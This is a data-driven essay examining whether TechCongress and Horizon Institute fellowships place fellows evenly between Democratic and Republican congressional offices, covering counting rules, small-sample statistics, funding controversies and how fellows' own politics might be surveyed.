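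Fellows start in January with three weeks of training on how Congress works, including how to write memos and prepare hearings. Khan notes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows have never worked in government. In 2026 the training ended with an event on Capitol Hill where fellows met staff from potential host offices, and interviews followed in February and March.

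TechCongress emails offices in both chambers with the fellows' names, biographies and contact details. Interested offices arrange interviews, and fellows can also approach offices themselves. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* encourages fellows to use these interviews to check whether an office's priorities, politics and way of working suit them. The office follows its own hiring process and can make an offer without TechCongress' approval, and the fellow can refuse it.

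Fellows may not get the placement they had in mind. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, recalls in *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that she hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

Hosting a fellow costs a congressional office nothing. For 2026, TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists stipends of $96,720 a year for mid-career fellows and the equivalent of $73,500 for early-career ones. Congressional rules forbid offices from adding to the stipend, so differences in office budgets should have little effect on which party's offices take fellows.

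The Horizon Institute for Public Service has separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Fellows take ten weeks of part-time remote training, and Horizon then introduces them to possible hosts within their track. Horizon says that most fellows receive several offers and choose among them. In 2026, matching took place in April and May, and most placements were due to start in the summer. Horizon pays fellows from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year for one or two years, and the host directs their work.

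Horizon recruits partly from the communities that the surveys cover. Its call for 2026 fellows appeared on an effective altruism job board, and an earlier call was posted on LessWrong under the title *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*.

In both programmes, the party split results from many separate decisions by fellows and offices, though the organisers can influence it through whom they admit and which introductions they make. TechCongress also sets a target. In its advert for the 2026 class, *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, it sought up to twenty people, half for Democratic offices and half for Republican ones. It does not appear to have said publicly what it does when too many fellows prefer offices of the same party.

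### Which party to record for each kind of host

Some hosts clearly belong to a party and others don't. The counts below follow these rules:

| Host | Party recorded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A member's personal office | The member's party | Sen. Ron Wyden: Democratic |
| A leadership office | The leader's party | Speaker Nancy Pelosi: Democratic |
| Committee majority or minority staff | The party that held that position at the time | House Judiciary minority, 2026: Democratic |
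| A committee with no side named | Not codable | House Appropriations, 2026 |
| A shared service of Congress | None | House Digital Service |
| A federal agency or the White House | None, but counted separately | Department of Energy |
| A think tank | None, but counted separately | RAND Corporation |

Committee placements are the main difficulty in identifying a fellow's party. Committee staff work either for the chair, who belongs to the majority party, or for the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member. A fellow listed only under the House Judiciary Committee could therefore be working for either party. Assigning every unlabelled fellow to the chair's party would be a poor solution, because it would count them all as Republican placements in 2025 and 2026.

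Even when a placement is labelled as majority or minority staff, the reader needs its date to identify the party. In June 2022 a TechCongress fellow joined the minority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which was then the Republican staff under Cathy McMorris Rodgers. By 2025 Republicans controlled the House, and the minority staffs were Democratic.

A leadership office is easy to code by party, but it has far more influence than a new member's office. The Speaker, for example, largely controls which bills reach the House floor. A count of placements weights both offices equally, so an even split between the parties can still give fellows more access to power in one party than in the other. Counts of committee placements have the same problem, because the majority sets the agenda.

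### The 2025 and 2026 fellows

Press coverage of a grant in 2022 said that TechCongress placed fellows in equal numbers of Democratic and Republican offices. TechCongress's website says that it has done so "in recent years", and TechCongress repeated the claim in an article about the 2026 fellows' orientation. In 2021 its founder told a House committee that the programme had had "great ideological diversity", referring to the fellows rather than their offices (House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, 2021).

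The claim about offices is easy to check for the latest two classes. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* names the host of each of the 14 fellows in the 2025 class, and a second TechCongress announcement with the same title does so for 15 fellows in 2026.

| Host | 2025 Democratic | 2025 Republican | 2026 Democratic | 2026 Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives' offices | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
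| Senators' offices | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Committee staff | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Side not named | | 0 | | 1 |

The 2025 class exactly matches the claim of an equal split. The 2026 class had 15 people, so the closest possible split was eight to seven. That was the split if the unlabelled fellow, La Chiara Landrum, worked for the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee. Her job was to improve the tracking and efficiency of the full committee's public meetings, which the chair's staff normally run. This suggests she worked for the majority, but she could also have worked for both sides or for the minority, which would make the split nine to six.

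TechCongress said that 16 people arrived in January 2026, but its roster, *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows*, lists no host office for the 16th. The class split equally between the parties only if both this fellow and Landrum went to Republicans.

The party split is closer to even when committee placements are included. Over the two years, 11 fellows worked in the personal offices of Democrats and seven in those of Republicans, so 61% of placements in members' offices were Democratic. With committees included, there were 15 Democratic and 13 Republican placements.

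The party count also depends on which page a researcher uses. The 2025 placement announcement puts one fellow on the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, but his entry in TechCongress' *january 2025 congressional innovation fellows* lists only the committee. A researcher who used only the biographies could not code his placement by party and would count six Democratic placements and seven Republican ones.

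Fellows' subjects differ by the party of the office they work in. Seven of the 15 fellows in Democratic offices had privacy in their portfolio, compared with none of the 13 in Republican offices. All three fellows whose portfolios mentioned export controls worked for Republican committee majorities. TechCongress recruits for particular subjects, which now include climate and energy, and its choice of subjects may affect how many offices of each party want its fellows. If it admitted many more privacy specialists, for example, an equal party split might be harder to reach.

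Four hosts took fellows in both years, although TechCongress has a policy against consecutive placements because ethics rules bar fellows from replacing paid staff. Three were Republican: Senator Mike Rounds and the majority staffs of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. The fourth was the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Half of the six Republican hosts in 2026 were repeat hosts, compared with one of the eight Democratic hosts. TechCongress may have had more trouble finding new Republican hosts, but four cases are too few to be sure, and different parts of a large committee may have taken the fellows in the two years.

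### Earlier fellows

TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists every class from 2016 to 2023. Applying the same rules to these classes gives the following results:

| Class | Fellows | Democratic | Republican | No party or not codable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 39 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2022 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 2023 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
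| 2026 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 124 | 60 | 43 | 21 |

The 2021 row includes ten early-career fellows from a class labelled 2021–2022. The 2024 class is missing from the lists. It probably had 14 members, since TechCongress said in 2025 that it had had 123 fellows in total, and the other classes up to then add up to 109.

In its first five years, TechCongress sent 22 fellows to Democrats and 13 to Republicans. These early classes don't contradict the claim of equal numbers, which covers only "recent years", but they mean it shouldn't be extended to the programme's whole history.

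The fellows listed from 2021 onwards include 38 in Democratic offices, 30 in Republican offices and 17 who can't be coded by party. One of the 17 worked for the House Digital Service, which serves members of both parties. Of the other 16, 15 worked for committees with no party named and one has no host listed. For the two parties' totals to be equal, 12 of the 16 would need to have worked for Republicans and four for Democrats.

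We can roughly estimate the party split of the 15 unlabelled committee fellows from the committee fellows whose side is known. Since 2021, ten fellows with a known side have worked for Republicans and seven for Democrats. If the unlabelled fellows split the same way, about nine would be Republican placements and six Democratic. The total since 2021 would then be about 44 Democratic placements and 39 Republican, or 53% Democratic. Leaving unlabelled committees out of the count therefore probably makes TechCongress look more Democratic than it is.

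In the 2023 class, seven placements were Democratic and four were Republican, but TechCongress didn't name a side for any of the nine committee fellows. The class could have split evenly, or as unevenly as 16 Democratic placements to four Republican. The lists therefore support "roughly equal" for recent years, but they can't confirm an exactly equal split in any class before 2025.

### Why agencies need a separate count

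The executive branch has no equivalent of majority and minority staff, and the president's party leads every department. Recording a fellow at the Department of Commerce as a Republican placement under Donald Trump and a Democratic one under Joe Biden would reflect when the fellow arrived more than anything the fellowship did.

Suppose a programme sent ten fellows to the Department of Commerce every year from 2023 to 2026. Labelling each placement by the president's party would give 20 Democratic placements and 20 Republican ones. The programme would appear balanced even though it had sent everyone to the same department without considering party. A programme that began in 2025 would appear entirely Republican.

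Many agency jobs also belong to the career civil service, whose members normally stay when a new president takes office. Political appointees set their priorities, but a fellow on a technical team may work mainly with career staff. Four people on the 2025 TechCongress roster worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models and develops standards. One led its work on the security of AI agents. A reader who saw that job recorded as "Republican" would learn little about the colleagues involved or their work.

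Those four were among six "AI Security Fellows" whom TechCongress placed in the executive branch, separately from the 14 in Congress. A fifth worked at the Department of Energy. The roster lists the sixth under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but her biography lists her at the Department of Health and Human Services. This discrepancy would affect a count by agency but not the party split in Congress.

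White House posts are closer to the president's political programme than most agency jobs, but some White House staff are career officials on loan from agencies. The best approach is to list executive placements separately, with the administration in office and, where possible, whether the fellow's supervisor was a political appointee or a career official. Neither TechCongress nor Horizon appears to publish this detail about supervisors.

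### Horizon's missing party figure

The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, that more than 80 fellows had started full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training and placing another 35 in 2026. The hosts included Congress, the White House, several federal agencies and think tanks. The advert does not give the number of fellows placed with each.

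The total may also depend on when counting starts. Horizon's fellowship grew out of an earlier one run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The earlier fellowship's first class had 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity policy, and it is unclear whether Horizon's total includes them.

The nine-to-six count comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025. The newspaper does not explain how it made the count, which years the count covers or whether it includes committee staff. The article refers to congressional offices "held by" Republicans and Democrats, which may mean only members' personal offices. It also mentions a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so the count could omit at least one committee placement.

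Counting committee placements could change the party split considerably. Including them lowered the combined TechCongress figure for 2025 and 2026 from 61% Democratic to 54%. If Horizon had six more fellows on Democratic committee staffs and two more on Republican ones, its nine-to-six Republican lead would become a 12-to-11 Democratic lead. There is no evidence that Horizon had these additional fellows, but its published figure is consistent with that possibility.

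The 2025 count also predates the 2026 class, Horizon's largest so far, so it can't describe Horizon's current fellows. If, for example, ten of the 35 new fellows went to Congress and eight of those chose Democratic offices, the cumulative count would change to 14 Democratic and 11 Republican placements.

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum," that their hosts decide what they work on, and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Like the TechCongress founder's testimony, this statement is about the fellows' own views, not how many work for each party.

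Horizon's party split is harder to summarise because some of its fellows work at think tanks. They have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation and at RAND, which describes itself as nonpartisan. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* also lists the Brookings Institution, which many people consider centrist or centre-left. Rating think tanks from left to right would require judgement, whereas a senator's party affiliation is public.

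### What other fellowships report

An even party split is not a standard figure for congressional fellowships. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) classifies programmes by career stage and subject, describing the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, for example, as "Mid-Career" and "Health".

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs one of the best-known fellowships for scientists. Its fellows choose assignments in congressional offices or federal agencies, according to Caltech's *Public Policy & Public Service Fellowships*. AAAS does not appear to advertise a party split for its placements, and such a figure could cover only the fellows in Congress.

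Engineers that the professional association IEEE-USA sends to Congress can attend the AAAS training and then look for an office themselves. According to IEEE-USA's *General Information*, they visit offices that interest them, interview and choose among the offers. This resembles the TechCongress process, but without an advertised target for each party. If a programme like this had an uneven party split, we could not tell whether the fellows preferred one party or its offices made more offers.

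The American Political Science Association (APSA) also lets its fellows choose. *Congressional Fellowship Placements*, published by APSA, says that fellows join a member's personal staff or a committee, and that a few from partner organisations work in agencies or elsewhere. APSA's roster for 2025–2026 lists the universities of its six political scientists but not their host offices. A researcher would need to find each placement from another source, such as the fellow's professional profile, to work out the party split.

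The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* calls the people the institute placed in January 2026 a "bipartisan group". Read literally, this describes the fellows' own parties, whereas the TechCongress claim is about the parties of the offices. A programme could place a bipartisan group of fellows entirely in Republican offices, or match the TechCongress claim by placing only Democrats in an equal number of offices on each side.

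Programmes aimed at conservatives often teach participants rather than place them in government offices, so there is no host office whose party can be counted. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Short-term policy programs* (2025) points readers to a guide to conservative and libertarian summer opportunities. It covers seminars, workshops and short fellowships that typically last from a few days to six weeks, many of which involve no government placement.

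The organiser's political leaning doesn't show what the participants' politics are either. According to that guide, most of the seminars want a politically diverse group. Anyone who went by the sponsor would misclassify a liberal student at a libertarian seminar. The party split of host offices doesn't appear to be available for any conservative fellowship that could be fairly compared with TechCongress or Horizon.

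### Different totals give different splits

The TechCongress split for 2025 is 50% Democratic and 50% Republican only if we leave out the six fellows in agencies. If we include them, 35% of fellows are in Democratic offices, 35% are in Republican offices, and 30% are in the executive branch. Counting those six as Republican because Trump was president for most of the year would raise the Republican share to 65%. The table shows how other choices change the result for both programmes.

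| Fellows counted | Democratic | Republican | Neither or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress 2025, Congress only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| TechCongress 2025, members' offices only | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| TechCongress 2025, with agency fellows | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| TechCongress 2026, known party only | 57% | 43% | Excluded |
| TechCongress 2026, all 16 arrivals | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| TechCongress, all listed classes in Congress | 48% | 35% | 17% |
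| TechCongress, all listed classes, known party only | 58% | 42% | Excluded |
| Horizon, congressional offices in the newspaper count | 40% | 60% | Excluded |
| Horizon, all of the 80 or more fellows | Under 8% | About 11% | About 81% |

The two Horizon rows use the same 15 people. A clear majority of the congressional placements that the Washington Examiner counted were in Republican offices, but only about one in nine of all Horizon fellows is known to have worked in one. That share is low because many fellows worked in agencies or think tanks, and perhaps because the newspaper missed some who worked in Congress.

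A cumulative count includes every placement a programme has made, while a current count includes only the fellows serving now. TechCongress's cumulative figure still reflects the 22-to-13 Democratic lead of its first five years, even though those fellowships have ended. Future classes would have to favour Republicans for the lifetime totals to become equal.

Horizon's placements can last two years, so adding the fellows present in 2025 to those present in 2026 would double-count anyone who stayed for both years. Counting each class once avoids this, but it gives two-year fellows the same weight as one-year fellows. A programme that wants to measure how much help each party received could instead count months of work.

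The fairest available comparison of the two programmes counts only congressional placements where the office's party is known. Republicans hosted 13 of TechCongress's 28 fellows in 2025 and 2026 (46%) and nine of Horizon's 15 (60%). These numbers are so small that if two of Horizon's nine had gone to Democrats instead, its Republican share would have been 47%, close to TechCongress's.

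## Does an even split of offices show that the fellows are politically balanced?

An even split of offices does not show that the fellows are politically balanced, because people can work for a party they don't support. A class can divide equally between Republican and Democratic offices even if none of its fellows leans right. The split depends on how many fellows lean right and on how often they, and the other fellows, go to Republican offices.

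### How many right-leaning fellows an even split allows

Let *f* be the share of fellows who lean right. Let *a* be the chance that a right-leaning fellow goes to a Republican office, and *b* the chance that any other fellow does. The Republican share of placements, *h*, is then

*h = fa + (1 − f)b*

An even split means that *h* = 0.5. If every right-leaning fellow goes to a Republican office (*a* = 1), then *f* can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how many of the other fellows also go to Republican offices.

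| Right-leaning share of all fellows | Share of other fellows who go to Republican offices | Right-leaning share of fellows in Republican offices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 47% | 10% |
| 20% | 38% | 40% |
| 30% | 29% | 60% |
| 40% | 17% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

The 5% row fits an imaginary cohort of 20 with one right-leaning fellow. That fellow and nine others work for Republicans, and the remaining ten work for Democrats. The programme could truthfully advertise an equal split between Republican and Democratic offices, even though nine of the ten fellows in Republican offices are not right-leaning.

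If some right-leaning fellows work for Democrats, *f* can also be higher than 0.5. For example, if fellows choose offices by subject rather than party, *a* and *b* might both be 0.5. The formula then gives an even split for any *f*, even if every fellow is conservative.

We could narrow the range if we knew how many of the fellows who don't lean right would refuse to work for a Republican. If at most 30% of the fellows who don't lean right went to Republican offices, at least 29% of the cohort would have to lean right to produce an even split. If up to 45% did, the minimum would be only 9%. TechCongress encourages fellows to consider an office's politics before accepting an offer, so some probably turn Republicans down, but no programme appears to publish how many.

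### When the programme sets the split

TechCongress advertised for a class with half its fellows in Democratic offices and half in Republican ones. If a programme meets such a target, *h* is 0.5 whatever the applicants' politics. An even split shows that the programme found enough willing fellows and offices for each party, but it doesn't show how hard it was to fill the places for either party.

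An even split also doesn't show how many offices from each party wanted a fellow. Suppose a programme has 14 fellows, and 40 Democratic offices and 10 Republican ones each ask for one. The programme could still place seven fellows with each party, even though four times as many Democratic offices asked. To show demand, it would need to publish the number of requests from each party.

A rule can also produce a one-sided split. ReNew Democracy Foundation's *The application is now open for the 2026 Fellowship* offers nine-month placements in "center-left" offices in the House of Representatives. Almost all of the hosts will presumably be Democrats, but that would not be evidence of whether Republican offices want fellows too.

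Programmes can influence placements without a formal rule. According to a TechCongress (2026) job advert, fellows work with the programme to choose a placement. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation of the programme, reports that fellows wanted staff to give very direct advice on placements. If staff advised undecided fellows to consider the party with fewer placements so far, *b* could rise without any change in the fellows' politics.

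Horizon does not appear to have a party target, and its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot has said it doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. The newspaper count of nine Horizon fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones is therefore better evidence of what fellows and offices chose, but it doesn't show how many of the 15 lean right.

### Small numbers

In a class of 15, each fellow accounts for almost seven percentage points. If every fellow had an equal chance of joining either party's office, the split would be nine to six or more uneven about 61% of the time, and ten to five or more uneven 30% of the time. A split of at least twelve to three would be harder to attribute to chance, since it would occur only 3.5% of the time. Horizon's Republican lead is therefore too small to show that its fellows or hosts favor Republican placements.

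Small numbers cause even more trouble when we try to work back from offices to fellows. Suppose we somehow knew that 90% of right-leaning fellows and 40% of the others go to Republican offices. We could then rearrange the formula:

*f = (h − b) / (a − b)*

With nine of 15 fellows in Republican offices, the estimated right-leaning share is 40%. It would be 27% with eight and 53% with ten, so one fellow's choice of job would move the estimate by 13 points.

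### What Republican offices' acceptance shows

Republican offices can turn fellows down, yet the published TechCongress rosters include at least 43 placements with Republicans. Those offices would be unlikely to accept fellows so often if they expected them to work against the party. TechCongress fellows are therefore probably acceptable to many Republicans, whatever the fellows' own politics.

For his evaluation, Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven senior staff who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. Seven of the ten decisions to take a fellow depended mainly on the member's committee assignments. An office has more use for a technologist if its member sits on a committee that deals with technology, so the host's party may depend partly on who happens to hold those seats.

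Most of those interviewed did not find technology policy especially partisan, with net neutrality as the main exception, but they noticed that Democrats tended to question companies harder and Republicans government agencies. One fellow warned that anyone who went further than their own side usually did should expect pushback. If fellows adapt to their office in this way, their work there is also weak evidence of their private views.

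The supervisors disagreed about how political a fellow's job should be. One had a firm policy of keeping fellows away from politically charged topics, which would make it easier to host someone who disagreed with the member. Another saw no reason to keep fellows out of politics and thought their political instincts were underrated. Shorr's questions for fellows covered how much it mattered whether they worked in a Republican or Democratic office, but not which party they supported.

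Supervisors spoke well of the fellows, and one rated them above some of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellows in Congress. However, all seven supervisors worked for offices that had chosen to take part, so an office that had rejected fellows for political reasons would not have been in the sample. Shorr also did not set out to look for weaknesses. The interviews were confidential, so we can't tell whether Republican supervisors were as pleased as Democratic ones.

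Some newer evidence of Republican demand doesn't depend on a fellowship programme's target. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff. This appears to be the first time a House member has directly hired someone to work only on AI. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Moran has introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, so he is not a typical Republican on this subject.

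Demand can also change with an election. Irwin noted that the party in power hires most of the AI experts on congressional committees, and expected Democrats to hire them in 2027 if Republicans lost the House. If fellowship placements follow the same pattern, the Democratic share could rise even if the next class of fellows has the same politics as the last.

### Fellows who became staff

A job offer is stronger evidence of a fellow's value than a placement is, because the office gets a fellow for free but has to pay a member of staff. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 TechCongress fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* names the five newest:

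| New employer | Party | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Cynthia Lummis | Republican | AI, export controls, data center permits |
| Representative John McGuire | Republican | Defense technology, cybersecurity, trade |
| Representative Jan Schakowsky | Democratic | Consumer protection, labor, telecommunications |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Side not named | Quantum technology, AI, cybersecurity |
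| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Side not named | Export controls, internet freedom |

Republicans therefore hired at least two of the five and Democrats at least one. The Foreign Affairs job may also be with Republicans, since that committee's majority staff hosted a fellow in 2025. The first two fellows to become permanent staff both went to work for Democrats, Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. TechCongress does not appear to have published a party breakdown for all 35.

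Offices probably care more about a permanent employee's politics than a temporary fellow's, so a Republican job offer makes it somewhat more likely that the fellow leans right, but it is far from proof. In the imaginary cohort of 20, suppose Republican offices have a 60% chance of hiring their one right-leaning fellow and a 20% chance of hiring each of the other nine. On average they would hire 0.6 right-leaning fellows and 1.8 others, so three-quarters of their hires would still not be right-leaning.

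Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished the programme went on to work in policy or public service. The figure isn't broken down by party, and the jobs may be outside government. The Washington Examiner treats job offers to former fellows as a sign of the organisation's lasting influence. The offers could also show that the offices valued the fellows' work, and both may be true.

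### The dispute over Horizon's funders

Horizon's critics have mostly objected to its funding and connections, regardless of which party hosts the fellows. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million.

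Politico named two Democratic senators who had Horizon fellows, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. This even split doesn't address the critics' objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

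Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. She called the network ideologically "homogenous," apparently referring to its beliefs about AI. A class of fellows with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could still agree that AI might cause human extinction, so even a survey of fellows' party identification would not test her claim.

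Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that fellows held varied views about the long-term risks of AI. He said Horizon had become independent of Open Philanthropy and did not screen applicants for belief in those risks. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows.

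However, Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship somewhat differently in a document last updated in August 2022, saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. A programme can recruit people for their interest in a subject without requiring them to agree about it, but people with that interest may well be more likely to hold certain beliefs. By the time Politico published its article, Horizon's description of the fellowship no longer included the passage about shared interests.

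Several host offices played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. These statements support Horizon's position that hosts direct the work, though the offices have an obvious interest in making them.

Other outlets repeated the story with their own emphasis. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the funding as covert influence. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called the funder "left-wing", which made a dispute about money and AI sound more partisan.

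The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in November 2025. It reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, on top of $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. It also pointed out that two of Horizon's leaders had worked at a Georgetown think tank founded by Jason Matheny, a prominent figure in effective altruism who had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The article repeated, word for word, the criticism from Stretton that Politico had published two years earlier.

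The newspaper's main example was Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists favor restricting chip sales to China, but so do national security hawks, who are common in Banks's party. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and the newspaper offered no direct evidence of it. The newspaper saw the placement as a sign of the funders' influence, though it would count as a sign of balance in a tally of offices by party.

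Horizon told the newspaper that its donors and fellows came from across the political spectrum and that it took no policy positions. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and the newspaper found that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money. That would rule out direct payments from AI companies, but most of the criticism concerns philanthropists with ties to those companies.

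TechCongress has attracted a milder version of the same complaint. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, acknowledges that the programme places fellows with both parties, but stresses that its founder, Travis Moore, once worked for a Democratic congressman and that early support came from the Ford Foundation and the think tank New America, which it considers left of center. Neither Moore's career nor the party of the fellows' offices is a reliable guide to the fellows' own politics.

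In 2026 the criticism widened to effective altruism as a whole and to other organisations concerned about AI. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) said that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI, and questioned those groups' independence. The same month, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini cites the EA Survey's 70% left-leaning share as one reason the movement is an easy target for Trump.

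These attacks may have made it riskier for a Republican office to host a Horizon fellow. If Republicans keep accepting the fellows anyway, that would be stronger evidence that the fellows are useful than the placements made before 2026. No party count for Horizon's 2026 class appears to be public.

A count that included dates and committee sides would show whether Horizon mostly helps one party, and whether Republicans have become less willing to take its fellows. It would not show whether a funder's interests affect the advice fellows give, or whether the public knows enough about who pays them. To investigate those questions, researchers would need to know who funds each fellow and what each works on. They could then check, for instance, whether offices with Horizon fellows changed their positions on AI more than similar offices without them.

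### Why community surveys can't fill the gap

The right-leaning share in the EA Survey, 4.5% in 2024, may not apply to fellows because the survey covers a different group. Most of its respondents live outside the United States, whereas TechCongress accepts only US citizens. Fellows have also chosen to apply for a job in government, passed a selection process and found an office that wanted them, and each step could change the political mix.

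Not all fellows come from the surveyed communities. Horizon has recruited on LessWrong and an effective altruist job board, but also through Binghamton University's careers service, which posted *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A TechCongress advert appeared on the job board of America's Future, a network for young conservatives and libertarians. Neither programme appears to publish how many of its fellows came through each channel.

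We don't know what share of the fellows come from effective altruism, and it matters a lot. Suppose that 4.5% of fellows from effective altruism lean right, and that 30% of the others do, as we might expect of Americans of a similar age and education. The right-leaning share of the class would be 4.5% if every fellow came from effective altruism, about 17% if half did, and 30% if none did. A class of 20 could therefore have anywhere from about one to six right-leaning fellows.

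Even if every fellow came from effective altruism and had the same politics as the survey's respondents, the percentage would be weak evidence about the politics of any particular class. A random group of 20 would have about a 40% chance of containing no right-leaning members.

### Asking the fellows

No policy fellowship appears to publish figures on its fellows' own politics. Horizon says its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" but gives no numbers. If it never asks fellows about their politics, the claim must be based on what staff happen to know.

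When a programme publishes no figures, critics may try to work out the participants' politics themselves. Jennifer Kabbany, editor-in-chief of the college news site The College Fix, told a House committee about an investigation into possible political bias in the Truman Scholarship, a federally funded award for future public servants that is supposed to be nonpartisan. Outsiders can look for political causes in published biographies, but many people leave their politics out, and someone who worked on climate policy or gun rights may not support the party associated with that issue.

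An anonymous survey would be more reliable. Researchers could ask each fellow to place themselves politically and name their host office's party, which would give *f*, *a* and *b* directly. Questions about AI risk could test Raji's claim that the network's members think alike. If the survey used the EA Survey's wording, researchers could compare fellows with effective altruists in the United States.

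However, anonymity is hard to protect in a small group. If a programme reported that one of its 15 fellows leaned right, colleagues could probably guess who it was. A left-leaning fellow in a Republican office might lose the staff's trust, or a chance of a permanent job, if the member learned of the fellow's answer. Fellows who saw that risk would be the most likely to skip the question, so the results could have the same differential non-response as the community surveys.

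Combining several classes would reduce the risk. The available TechCongress rosters since 2021 list 85 fellows in Congress, enough to publish an overall left–right split without identifying anyone. But if 5% leaned right, that would be only about four people. Their choices of office would give only a weak estimate of *a*, and a table showing where they worked could still identify them. Several programmes would have to pool their answers to publish that table safely.

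If a programme asked about politics on its application form, applicants might suspect that their answers affected who was selected, and offices might doubt that the programme was nonpartisan. An outside researcher could avoid much of this by surveying fellows after they had left their host offices and giving the programme only the combined results.
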